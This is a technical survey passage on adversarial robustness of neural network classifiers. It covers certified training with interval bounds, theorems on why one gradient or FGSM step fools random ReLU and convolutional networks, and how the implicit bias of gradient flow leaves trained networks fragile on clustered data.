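Certified training trains a network so that a verifier can prove its predictions safe. All recent state-of-the-art methods for it are built around interval bounds, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks, which De Palma attributes to loose bounds giving smoother and more continuous losses.

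Several current methods combine the two limits on the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the loss under a PGD attack and the loss computed from interval bounds. SABR instead computes interval bounds for a small box around the attacked input.

Verification after training uses tighter bounds from the same family as Fast-Lin. A leading verifier, αβ-CROWN, combines pairs of linear bounds with branch and bound. If the bounds are inconclusive for an image, the verifier splits an undecided neuron into on and off cases, recomputes the bounds for each, and continues until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

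De Palma added another term that makes the network's last hidden layer resemble that of a "teacher" network trained on PGD attacks. The results on CIFAR-10 follow.

| Attack size | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | certified training | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| 2/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 8/255 | certified training | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
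| 8/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |

The teachers' certified figures come from the first 500 test images. Both teachers resist AutoAttack better than the certified networks do, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about them. At 8/255, any upper limit on either teacher's loss is therefore too high to be useful, even for images on which every known attack fails.

At 8/255, the certified network's accuracy under attack is only 1.35 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy. Better bounds could raise this network's certified accuracy by at most that much, so the main weakness is the network's own accuracy, which is 55% without any attack.

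Certified accuracy at this attack size is only three points higher than Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four methods, including plain interval training, and compared them across the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. At 8/255 the four gave broadly similar results, and plain interval training was still among the best for users who put ordinary accuracy first. At 2/255 the newer methods had a clearer advantage.

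Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, every method did worse, so many published figures are probably too high.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at a perturbation size of 8/255. The best certified results at that size come from Lipschitz networks, whose architecture limits how fast the scores can change with the input.

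## Random networks: neurons switch, yet one step works

At ordinary attack sizes, almost no FGSM step leaves every neuron's sign unchanged, so a guarantee that requires this can't explain why FGSM works. The step can still work if the gradient changes little when neurons switch, as in networks with random weights. Hundreds of neurons switch during an attack on such a network, but several theorems prove that one gradient step is enough to change its prediction. Real networks also have random weights before training starts.

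### The random model

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with one hidden layer and one output,

f(x) = (1/√k) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x),

where the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. There are k hidden neurons and d inputs, and no biases. The entries of each wⱼ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, and each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is fixed before anyone draws the weights, and its Euclidean length is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

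On this scale every pre-activation is a standard Gaussian, and about half the neurons are on. The output adds up k terms with random signs, so it averages zero and has variance 1/2. The gradient is the sum of aⱼwⱼ/√k over the neurons that are on. Each wⱼ has length close to 1, so the gradient's squared length is also about 1/2.

If f were linear, the distance from x to the decision boundary would be |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂. The numerator and denominator are both typically about 0.71, so this distance is about 1, while x has length √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, so a perturbation that reaches the boundary would be about 1/55 as long as the image. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so only this relative length matters.

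### Why one step is enough

Suppose a step along the gradient would change a linear function's output by η. In a nonlinear network, the actual change differs from η by at most

|η| · max ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖₂ / ‖∇f(x)‖₂,

where the maximum is over all δ no longer than the step. Bubeck and colleagues prove this by integrating the slope along the step. A single step must therefore flip the sign of the output if the output is not too large, the gradient is not too short, and the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its length nearby. In their proof, η is at least ten times the output, and the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its guaranteed length.

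The limits on the output and the gradient's length come from averaging many independent terms. The gradient's stability is harder to prove, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. Each neuron that switches adds or removes one term aⱼwⱼ/√k, of length 1/√k. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so s switched neurons change the gradient by only about √(s/k). If 1% of the neurons switch, the gradient changes by about 0.1, or 14% of its length. In the |x₁ − x₂| network, one neuron supplies the whole gradient, so a single switch can reverse it.

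### Conditions on the width

Daniely and Schacham (2020) began this line of work in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* with networks that narrow quickly. Their Theorem 3.1 covers random ReLU networks of constant depth. As the input dimension d grows, each layer's width becomes a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's, but even the last hidden layer's width grows without limit. For any fixed non-zero input x, the probability that gradient flow flips the output's sign within a distance of ‖x‖₂/√d, up to logarithmic factors, tends to 1.

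Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so it follows the gradient as it turns. The proof therefore needs the gradient only to stay long enough throughout a ball around x, not to stay nearly constant. If a random matrix maps many dimensions to far fewer, one can delete a large share of its columns and the image of the unit ball will still contain a ball of fixed radius. Inactive neurons in effect delete columns from the next layer's matrix. Multiplying the matrices together then gives a minimum length for the gradient throughout the ball around x, whichever neurons have switched.

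Daniely and Schacham also attacked trained networks that separated even from odd MNIST digits, with images scaled to length 28. Most of the adversarial examples that gradient descent found were within a few units of the original image. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that their theorem holds without the narrowing layers.

Bubeck and colleagues proved much of this conjecture for one hidden layer, and replaced gradient flow with a single step. Their Theorem 2 allows a failure probability γ and requires

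k ≥ C₁ d log² d and d/log d ≥ C₂ log⁴ k · log(1/γ)

for some constants C₁ and C₂. A step whose length is at most a constant times √log(1/γ) then flips the sign with probability at least 1 − γ. The hidden layer must be somewhat wider than the input, but its width can grow almost as fast as exp(d^0.24). Daniely and Schacham's theorem covers hidden layers much narrower than the input, so widths close to d remained open.

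For activation functions whose slope changes smoothly, Theorem 1 of Bubeck and colleagues drops the requirement that k exceed d. It needs only k ≥ C₁ log³(1/γ) and d ≥ C₂ log(k/γ) log(1/γ), with different constants.

### Three scales of distance

The two theorems differ because of what happens at very short distances. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales around an input of length √d. At the macroscopic scale, where the perturbation is about as long as the input, the function can be very complicated. At the mesoscopic scale, where the perturbation is much shorter than √d, the function is almost linear. The adversarial step has a length of about 1, so it falls at this scale.

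The microscopic scale covers distances well below 1 and matters only for the ReLU. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches, so its rate of change is unbounded over short enough distances. A standard proof bounds the gradient's change on a fine grid of points, then uses smoothness to cover the points in between. The second step fails here because the gradient can jump between grid points.

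Bubeck and colleagues count switches instead. With high probability, at most 4d neurons can switch within a tiny neighbourhood of any grid point, and no group of 4d neurons contributes more than about √(d/k) to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors. This contribution is small only if k is much larger than d, which is why the width has a lower limit.

The theorem's constants are too large for real image sizes. With d = 3,072 and k = 100,000, the proof's upper bound on how much the gradient can change within a distance of 1 is about 113, which is 160 times the gradient's length. The theorem describes what happens as d grows, so evidence for practical sizes has to come from experiments or less rigorous calculations.

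The experiments agree with the theorem at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues drew random networks and inputs, and looked for the shortest gradient step that flipped the output's sign. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, they found such a step for all 10,000 samples. The required step size hardly changed with d or k. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although deeper ones needed larger d and k before every sample flipped.

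### From the gradient step to FGSM

These theorems cover steps of bounded Euclidean length along the gradient, but the first-order effect of FGSM depends on the gradient's ℓ1 norm.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) describes the gradient exactly. The activation pattern at x depends on the weights only through the pre-activations wⱼ·x, so the parts of the wⱼ perpendicular to x are still independent Gaussians once the pattern is known. The gradient is therefore a small multiple of x plus a Gaussian vector perpendicular to x. In high dimensions, the gradient's entries are close to independent Gaussians with variance 1/(2d).

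The average absolute value of a Gaussian is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up d entries gives

‖∇f‖₁ ≈ √(d/π),

which is about 31 for d = 3,072. A typical output of √(1/2) then requires

ε ≈ √(π/(2d)) ≈ 0.023.

This calculation assumes one wide hidden layer, Gaussian weights, no biases and input entries with a root mean square of 1. For pixels between 0 and 1 with a root mean square of 0.5, the required ε is half as large, about 0.011 (about 3/255).

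The output varies across random networks, and inputs with larger outputs need a larger ε to flip. By the same approximation, a step of 8/255 flips about 83% of inputs whose root mean square is 1, and over 99% of those whose root mean square is 0.5.

If f is the difference between two classes' scores, the logit margin is f or −f, depending on the true class. FGSM raises the loss whenever it lowers this margin, even if the margin's sign doesn't change.

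The result of Bubeck and colleagues extends to FGSM with different constants. The sign step has Euclidean length ε√d. If the gradient changes by at most D₂ along the way, in the Euclidean norm, the margin falls by at least

ε√d (0.8‖∇f‖₂ − D₂),

because ‖∇f‖₁ is about 0.8√d‖∇f‖₂. Their bound on D₂ covers every direction within a ball, including the sign direction. Daniely and Schacham's theorem doesn't carry over in this way, because it controls the gradient's length and allows its direction to change.

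Bubeck and colleagues also point out that the attacker could move along Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, which doesn't depend on the input. About half the terms are on at any given x, so the slope in this direction is 1/2 rather than 0.71, and the step has to be √2 times longer. For FGSM, the typical ε rises from 0.023 to about 0.032. One fixed pattern of pluses and minuses, reversed for the other class, would therefore work on most inputs, much as one did on Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier.

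### Hundreds of neurons switch

A neuron switches if the hyperplane where its pre-activation is zero passes between the old and the new input. If the perturbation turns the input by an angle θ, in radians, this happens with probability θ/π. For an input of dimension d = 3,072, a random perturbation of length 1 turns the input by about 1/√d, so it switches 0.57% of the neurons, or about 570 in a hidden layer of 100,000.

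Bubeck and colleagues' own upper bound on this probability is 7.3% for the same d, which is valid but about 13 times too high. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) prove that, for two fixed inputs of equal length, the share of switched neurons is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the distance between the inputs, with high probability.

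The stability radius, here the smallest value of |wⱼ·x|/‖wⱼ‖₁, is much smaller than the step. Among k standard Gaussians, the one nearest to zero has an average absolute value of about √(π/2)/k, and each ‖wⱼ‖₁ is about √(2d/π), so the radius averages

r ≈ π/(2k√d).

| One hidden layer, d = 3,072, k = 100,000 | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stability radius | π/(2k√d) | 0.0000003 |
| ε that flips a typical input | √(π/(2d)) | 0.023 |
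| Share of neurons that switch at this ε | ε/π | 0.7% |
| Number of neurons that switch | kε/π | 720 |

The share in the table is slightly above 0.57% because this sign step has length 1.25. The calculation assumes the step is unrelated to the weights, which is nearly true because each of the 100,000 neurons contributes only a small part of the gradient.

The successful step is about 80,000 times the stability radius. This ratio is about 0.8k for any input dimension d, so widening the hidden layer weakens the guarantee based on fixed signs but doesn't change the ε that the attack needs.

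For a very wide hidden layer, we can also calculate how much of the first-order effect survives the switches. Outputs at different inputs are then jointly Gaussian, so the gradient at x determines the expected output after the step. Only neurons that are on at both ends carry over the predicted change. In high dimensions the step is almost perpendicular to x, and the expected change is

(1 − θ/π) × the first-order prediction.

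The step loses a fraction of its effect equal to the fraction of neurons that switch. At ε = 0.023 this is 0.7%, and the random error is smaller than that.

The formula also holds for long steps. A step perpendicular to x always turns it by less than 90 degrees, so at least half of the first-order effect remains at any ε. FGSM therefore raises the loss of a very wide random network with one hidden layer and thousands of inputs with high probability at every step size. Up to half of the neurons may switch, but this does not cause a reversal like the one in the |x₁ − x₂| network.

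### Input dimension

The ε needed for a typical input is proportional to 1/√d. With each input scaled to a root mean square of 1, it is 0.045 for a 784-pixel MNIST image, 0.023 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.003 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

This matches the √d growth in the gradient's ℓ1 norm that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reported. The theorems on random networks also show that the gradient stays nearly the same along the step. Tanay and Griffin's objection that the score grows just as fast doesn't apply here, because random weights are unrelated to the input.

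### More hidden layers

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any constant number of hidden layers, ℓ. Let d_min and d_max be the smallest and largest widths in the network, counting the input. Their Theorem 1.1 requires

d_min ≥ c₁ (log d_max)^c₂ · log(1/γ),

and concludes that, with probability at least 1 − γ, one gradient step flips the output's sign and leaves it at least as far from zero as before. The step's length relative to the input is at most c₃√(log(1/γ)/d). The three constants depend only on ℓ. Layers can widen and narrow in any order, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another.

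At a fixed input, replacing the neurons' on and off states with independent coin tosses doesn't change the gradient's distribution, because each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. The gradient is therefore equally likely to point in any direction. Since the network has no biases, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, and the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ is typically about 1 at any depth. So the first-order estimate of ε = 0.023 for CIFAR-10 applies to deep networks too, and depth matters only through the change in the gradient.

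To control that change, Bartlett and colleagues separate it by layer. With two hidden layers and one output, let D₁ and D₂ be the activation matrices at x, and D₁′ and D₂′ those at a nearby input. The gradients are the rows V D₂W₂D₁W₁ and V D₂′W₂D₁′W₁, and their difference is

V D₂W₂(D₁ − D₁′)W₁ + V(D₂ − D₂′)W₂D₁′W₁.

The first term contains only the switches in the first layer, and the second only those in the second layer. With ℓ layers there are ℓ such terms. Each is a product of the map from the input to one layer, the switches in that layer, and the map from that layer to the output. The proof bounds these factors separately.

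The difficulty of the proof for a given layer depends on the narrowest layer before it. After a ball of inputs around x passes through this bottleneck, its image has no more dimensions than the bottleneck has neurons, so the fine grid used in the proof can be much smaller than a grid over the input space. If a later layer is not much wider than the bottleneck, only a small fraction of its neurons can switch anywhere in the ball, and Daniely and Schacham's reasoning applies. If it is much wider, Bartlett and colleagues adapt the argument used for networks with one wide hidden layer.

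This theorem requires networks even further from practical sizes than the theorem for a single hidden layer does. Its proof assumes that d_min is at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) · log(1/γ), for an unspecified constant C. If C is at least 1 and γ is at most 1/3, a network with one hidden layer whose widest layer has 1,000 neurons would need more than 10²⁰⁰ neurons in its narrowest layer. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

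### Very deep networks are nearly constant

The restriction to constant depth is partly necessary. Theorem 3.1 of Bartlett and colleagues considers ℓ ≥ d³ hidden layers of equal width k, where k is between (ℓd)²⁰ and exp(√ℓ). For large enough d, with probability at least 0.9, any two inputs x and y of length 1 satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| / |f(x)| ≤ C √(log d / d).

The right-hand side is below 1 for large d, so all inputs of length 1 receive the same class. The network has no biases, so scaling an input can't change its class, and every non-zero input therefore receives that same class. The network has no adversarial examples, but it is useless as a classifier.

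This happens because each ReLU layer brings inputs closer together in direction. In a wide layer, two inputs at an angle θ come out at an angle θ′ given by

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

Inputs at right angles to each other leave the first layer at about 71 degrees, and the angle keeps shrinking, though ever more slowly.

For CIFAR-10, d³ is 29 billion layers, so the theorem gives little idea of when depth starts to protect a network. The calculation for very wide layers gives a better estimate. Each layer multiplies the surviving share of the first-order effect by 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs as they enter that layer. Combining this with the formula for θ′ gives, for L hidden layers and a small ε,

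surviving share ≈ (1 + Lε/(3π))⁻³.

| Hidden layers | Share of the first-order effect left at ε = 0.023 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

A larger ε can't always make up for the lost share, because the surviving share falls as ε grows. The product of ε and the surviving share is largest at ε = 3π/(2L), where the step changes the output by about 1.1√d/L times its typical size. For d = 3,072, no single FGSM step in this range flips typical inputs once the network has more than about 60 hidden layers. This depth limit grows with √d, which fits Bubeck and colleagues' finding that deeper networks needed a larger d before every sample flipped. These estimates assume layers much wider than the network is deep, and no biases or skip connections, so they don't apply to a residual network such as ResNet56.

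### Networks of any width

Bubeck and colleagues left open what happens when the hidden layer is exponentially wide. They suspected that this case might differ in nature, because the random network then approaches a Gaussian process. Montanari and Wu showed that the attack still works.

Their Theorem 2.1 covers networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian weights in both layers, where k and d can grow to infinity at any relative rates. The probability that one gradient step flips the sign tends to 1, while the step's length relative to the input tends to zero. The step size may grow with d, but arbitrarily slowly. The activation function only has to be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. The ReLU meets these conditions.

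Montanari and Wu avoid the conditions on width because they need the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient at x. Earlier one-step proofs showed that the gradient is nearly constant throughout a ball, which requires control over exponentially many possible perturbations. The gradient at x depends on the weights, so Montanari and Wu can't treat its direction as fixed. They condition on the few projections of the weight matrix that determine the gradient and the output, and treat the rest as a fresh Gaussian matrix. The output after the step then depends on a small number of averages over the neurons.

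The theorem doesn't give the rate at which the failure probability falls. A second theorem gives explicit probabilities if the activation's slope is bounded, and a third extends the attack to several layers. The proof covers only steps along the gradient, so it doesn't automatically apply to FGSM, although the calculation above suggests that the sign step behaves the same way when the hidden layer is very wide.

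### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so its matrix has far fewer independent entries than the theorems above assume. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) handles this by applying the same rotation to the vector of d channel values at every position of the input. Random weights favour no direction, so every rotated copy of the input is equally likely to receive a given class.

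If both classes occur on a substantial share of the rotated copies, an isoperimetric inequality shows that almost every copy lies close to both classes. For ReLU networks of constant depth, this gives an adversarial example within τ/√(d − 2) times the input's length, and often closer. Such an example exists with high probability once τ is well above log d. The theorem puts no upper limit on the width, but the number of channels in every layer, including the input, must grow faster than the logarithm of the total input size.

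Here d is the number of channels at one position, whereas before it was the total number of inputs. A colour image has three channels, so √(d − 2) is 1 and the bound is no use for ordinary images. The proof also doesn't help an attacker, because it doesn't give the direction of the adversarial example.

Daniely also proves a version for odd activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, with no limit on depth. This version requires random weights only in the first layer. It is consistent with the result on very deep ReLU networks because a network built from odd functions without biases gives opposite outputs for x and −x, so it can't assign every input to the same class.

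Daniely and Mehalel (February 2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step also works. For an input whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value, a step of constant Euclidean length flips the output's sign with probability at least 0.95. If most entries are not close to zero, the step is about 1/√N of the input's length, where N is the number of entries. Even on a random linear classifier, no attack could succeed with a change smaller than this by more than a constant factor.

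The theorem assumes constant depth and a width that doesn't grow too much from layer to layer. The number of channels must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions, and at most the number of positions. The positions also have to form a group, which for an image means that the filters wrap around its edges.

Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by a product of three factors: the size of the gradient's largest entries, how much the convolutions can stretch a vector, and the change in the activation slopes. The first factor tends to zero as the number of positions grows. They bound the second with a Fourier decomposition, which splits a convolution into many small independent blocks that standard random-matrix methods can handle.

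The third factor rules out the ReLU because the proof requires an activation with a continuous second derivative. Smooth approximations to the ReLU qualify. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would prove the result for the ReLU itself. So far, the one-step guarantee for random ReLU networks covers only fully connected layers. For random convolutional ReLU networks, the only result is Daniely's proof that adversarial examples exist.

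### Upper limits on the damage

An upper limit shows whether a cleverer attack could succeed with a much smaller ε. Dirksen and colleagues study the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of perturbation, anywhere in the input space. For random ReLU networks with L hidden layers of width N and no biases, they prove that the constant for ℓ∞ perturbations is

d √ln(eL),

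up to a fixed factor above and below, with high probability. The layers must be at least about dL⁶ ln(eL) wide. For a CIFAR-10 network with ten hidden layers, that is around ten billion neurons per layer, even before multiplying by the unspecified constant.

The random networks' weights are scaled so that an input of length √d gives an output of about √d. Therefore, no perturbation smaller than a constant divided by √(d ln(eL)) can flip the classification of a typical input. The FGSM estimate, √(π/(2d)), also scales as 1/√d, so for a very wide network with one hidden layer, FGSM is within a constant factor of the best possible attack.

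The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. For ℓp perturbations with p between 1 and 2, it is proportional to √(d ln(eL)). For p of 2 or more, it is proportional to d^(1−1/p) √ln(eL), so the factor in d rises from √d for Euclidean perturbations to d for ℓ∞ ones. With symmetric random biases of bounded density, the lower bounds still hold, but the known upper bounds grow with √L and with the square root of the logarithm of the width.

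The Lipschitz constant doesn't fall with depth, even though very deep random networks are almost constant on inputs of equal length. This is possible because the gradient stays large as depth grows but changes direction over shorter and shorter distances, so the output rises and falls by small amounts with little net change. Extrapolating linearly from the gradient at x still suggests that a step of 0.023 will flip the output for a typical input, but it doesn't, because the gradient changes a short way along the step.

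*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) uses mean field theory, which treats the pre-activations of very wide layers as Gaussian, to bound how much a perturbation of fixed size can change a network's output vector. The bounds cover perturbations measured in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, and the paper reports that they were tight in experiments. When the perturbation has a limited Euclidean length and the output change is measured by the largest change in any single output, the bound does not depend on the input or output dimension. This agrees with the one-layer model, where the gradient's Euclidean length is about 0.71 for any d.

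Kumano and colleagues call this change in the outputs the adversarial loss. It is different from the cross-entropy loss, which can rise by at most 2B if no score changes by more than B.

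## Networks trained by gradient flow on clustered data

Training moves the weights away from their random starting values, so theorems about random networks may not hold for a trained classifier. Several theorems describe the weights that training reaches in networks with one hidden layer, assuming the data fall into well-separated clusters. A robust classifier exists for such data, so any fragility comes from training. These theorems measure perturbations by Euclidean length and do not analyse FGSM, so working out what they imply for a sign step requires a further calculation.

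### What gradient flow converges to

Gradient flow here changes the weights to reduce the training loss, rather than moving the input. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and the implicit bias of a training method is its tendency to end at some of these solutions rather than others. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about this bias. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training point is on the correct side, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches a solution of

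minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, f is the network's single output, and the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. A "solution" is a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are first-order conditions for an optimum. Such a point need not be optimal.

When small weights still give every training point an output of at least 1, the margin is large relative to the size of the weights. For a linear classifier without a bias, maximising this margin also maximises the Euclidean distance from the training points to the decision boundary. Vardi and colleagues show that these two aims can conflict in a ReLU network.

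The KKT conditions also give a formula for each neuron's incoming weights:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ,

where vⱼ is the neuron's outgoing weight, no λᵢ is negative, and the sum runs over the training points at which the neuron is on. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight therefore adds inputs from the positive class and subtracts inputs from the negative class.

### Clusters that a robust network can separate

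Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, draw inputs from k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has one label and a mean μ of length √d, and each input is a mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 per coordinate. The means are nearly orthogonal, so any two are about √(2d) apart. The exact condition is

k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10,

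where p is the largest absolute inner product between two means.

This condition is hard to meet at practical sizes. Ten exactly orthogonal clusters in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image need σ below 0.017, which limits the noise to a length of about 0.9, while the cluster means have a length of 55. With σ = 1, even two clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions.

A robust network for these data needs only one neuron per cluster, with incoming weights 4μ/d, where μ is the cluster's mean, a bias of −2 and the cluster's label as its outgoing weight. The neuron's pre-activation is 2 at μ and about −2 at the other clusters' means. With noise, these values stay above 1 and below −1, respectively, with high probability. Each weight vector has length 4/√d, so a perturbation of length √d/8 changes a pre-activation by at most 1/2, and no neuron switches on or off.

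This network therefore predicts the correct label under every perturbation of Euclidean length up to √d/8, which includes every perturbation that changes each coordinate by at most 1/8. An FGSM step of size ε ≤ 1/8 always raises the loss, because no neuron changes sign, but never changes the prediction.

### Why the trained network generalises

Gradient flow finds a different network, which also classifies new inputs correctly. Frei and colleagues prove this for any number of hidden neurons, provided the training set has at least k ln² d points, which is enough to include every cluster with high probability. The proof also sets an upper limit on the size of the training set, which grows faster than any power of d.

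The neurons with positive outgoing weights must together have a large component along each positive cluster's mean, because otherwise the network could not reach an output of 1 on that cluster's training points. Frei and colleagues show that these components are similar in size for all clusters of the same class. A new input from a positive cluster has an inner product of about d with training points from its own cluster and a much smaller one with all others. Its own cluster therefore contributes a fixed amount to the output, and the other clusters together can't cancel it.

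### One direction that flips almost every input

The formula for wⱼ also explains the network's weakness. Let u be the sum of all the cluster means, each multiplied by its label. A training point xᵢ has an inner product of about yᵢd with u, and its coefficient in wⱼ has the sign of yᵢvⱼ. The two factors of yᵢ cancel, so every training point's contribution to wⱼ·u has the sign of vⱼ. Moving an input along −u can therefore only lower the pre-activations of neurons with positive outgoing weights and only raise those of neurons with negative ones.

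For an input from a positive cluster, the proof splits this move into two stages. Some neurons with negative outgoing weights may be off initially, and raising their pre-activations has no effect until they switch on. Frei and colleagues show that none of these pre-activations is far below zero, so a short first stage turns all of these neurons on. In the second stage, the output falls at a guaranteed rate, from at most 2 to −1 or below. Inputs from negative clusters move along +u instead.

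The whole move is at most a constant times u/(ck), where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. Since u has length about √(kd), the length of the perturbation is at most of order

√(d/(c²k)).

With balanced classes this is proportional to √(d/k), while the clusters are √(2d) apart and the robust network withstands perturbations of size √d/8. The gap therefore widens as the number of clusters k grows. However, the proof's constants are large. For noise-free orthogonal clusters in high dimensions they give about 18√(d/k), which is less than the distance between clusters only if k is greater than about 160.

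The direction u depends on the data distribution, not on the particular input, the network's width or its starting weights. One perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, changes the classification of almost all new inputs for every network that gradient flow might converge to. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier had the same property. Frei and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier also classifies new inputs correctly when the clusters are tight, but is more robust, because changing its answer takes a perturbation of order √d.

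The earlier theorem of Vardi and colleagues assumes that the m training points are themselves nearly orthogonal. Adding a single vector, of length at most of order √(d/(c²m)), then flips the network's classification of every training point. If the points are exactly orthogonal, m can be as large as (d + 1)/3, and at that size the length is bounded by a constant. The theorem covers only the training points of datasets smaller than the input dimension, but in their experiments the same perturbation also flipped almost all the points in much larger datasets.

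### What a sign step does to the averaged classifier

These theorems prove that a fixed direction works, but the attacker following FGSM uses the gradient at x. To compare the two, it helps to know which classifier training finds. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjecture that on orthogonal clusters, gradient flow from very small initial weights approaches a multiple of

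f(x) = max(0, P·x) − max(0, N·x),

where P is the sum of the positive cluster means and N the sum of the negative ones. However wide the hidden layer, the network then behaves like two neurons.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for gradient descent with a finite number of steps, small initial weights and fixed outgoing weights. Each neuron's incoming weights approach an almost equally weighted average of cluster means. This makes the network vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k), while the best classifier withstands perturbations of order √d.

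Averaging keeps the weights small. With ten balanced, orthogonal clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the averaged classifier can output 1 at every cluster mean with ½‖θ‖² = 0.08. The robust network needs ½‖θ‖² of about 10, mostly because of its biases.

On the averaged classifier, an FGSM step of any size raises the loss of every correctly classified input, even if neurons switch. Suppose the true class is positive and the output is m > 0, so that the first neuron is on. If both neurons are on, the step lowers P·x − N·x by ε‖∇f‖₁. If only the first is on, the step lowers P·x by that amount. Since max(0, a) − max(0, b) never exceeds max(0, a − b), in both cases the new output is at most

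max(0, m − ε‖∇f‖₁),

which is below m. The argument for the negative class is the same with the neurons exchanged. It applies to any P and N, so the clusters need not be orthogonal.

A step that raises the loss may still not make the prediction wrong. Noise leaves the second neuron off for about half the inputs from positive clusters, and the gradient at those inputs contains only P. Since P and N are orthogonal, a step along the gradient can't turn the second neuron on. As the step lengthens, the output falls to zero and stays there. The direction u avoids this because it also contains N. A sign step isn't exactly orthogonal to N, so it may or may not turn the neuron on.

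When both neurons are on, FGSM's direction is −sign(u), and the size it needs depends on how the means are spread over the coordinates. If their entries look like independent Gaussians with variance 1, ‖u‖₁ is about 0.8d√k, and the output reaches zero at

ε ≈ 1.25/√k.

The required ε is 0.40 for ten clusters, compared with 0.023 for a typical random network on CIFAR-10-sized inputs. Training on a few clean clusters therefore gives a much less fragile classifier than random weights. If each mean instead lies along its own coordinate axis, the required ε is √d/k, or 5.5. Rotating the data in this way leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged, so a Euclidean theorem alone can't determine how large a sign step must be.

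### An activation that favours robustness

The fragility depends on the activation function as well as the data. Min and Vidal replace the ReLU by

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹,

which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. For an input of length 1, the output is the ReLU's output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x, so a neuron responds weakly to inputs that point in a different direction.

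This changes what the neurons learn early in training, when their weights are small and mainly change direction. With p = 1, a neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards the sum of the positive examples that activate it minus the sum of the negative ones, with every example weighted equally, which favours the class average. With p ≥ 3, examples at a smaller angle to the neuron get more weight, which favours a single cluster.

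The next table compares four classifiers on noise-free orthogonal clusters, with half the K clusters in each class. For each classifier, it gives the smallest distance an input must move from a cluster mean before the output can change sign, as a fraction of the mean's length.

| Classifier | Formula | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ReLU neurons, one per class | 1/√K | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, no biases | 1/√(K/2 + 1) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
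| One ReLU neuron per cluster, with the biases used by Frei and colleagues | 1/√2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One squared ReLU (p = 2) per cluster, no biases | 1/√2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

No classifier can withstand perturbations larger than 0.71 at every cluster mean, because this is half the distance between two means. In the network with biases, halving the input brings the output to zero, but changing the output's sign takes a perturbation larger than 0.71. Learning each cluster separately barely helps an ordinary ReLU network without biases, since an attacker can slightly activate all the neurons of the other class and their outputs add up. Squaring the ReLU outputs makes small ones much smaller, so their sum stays small however many clusters there are.

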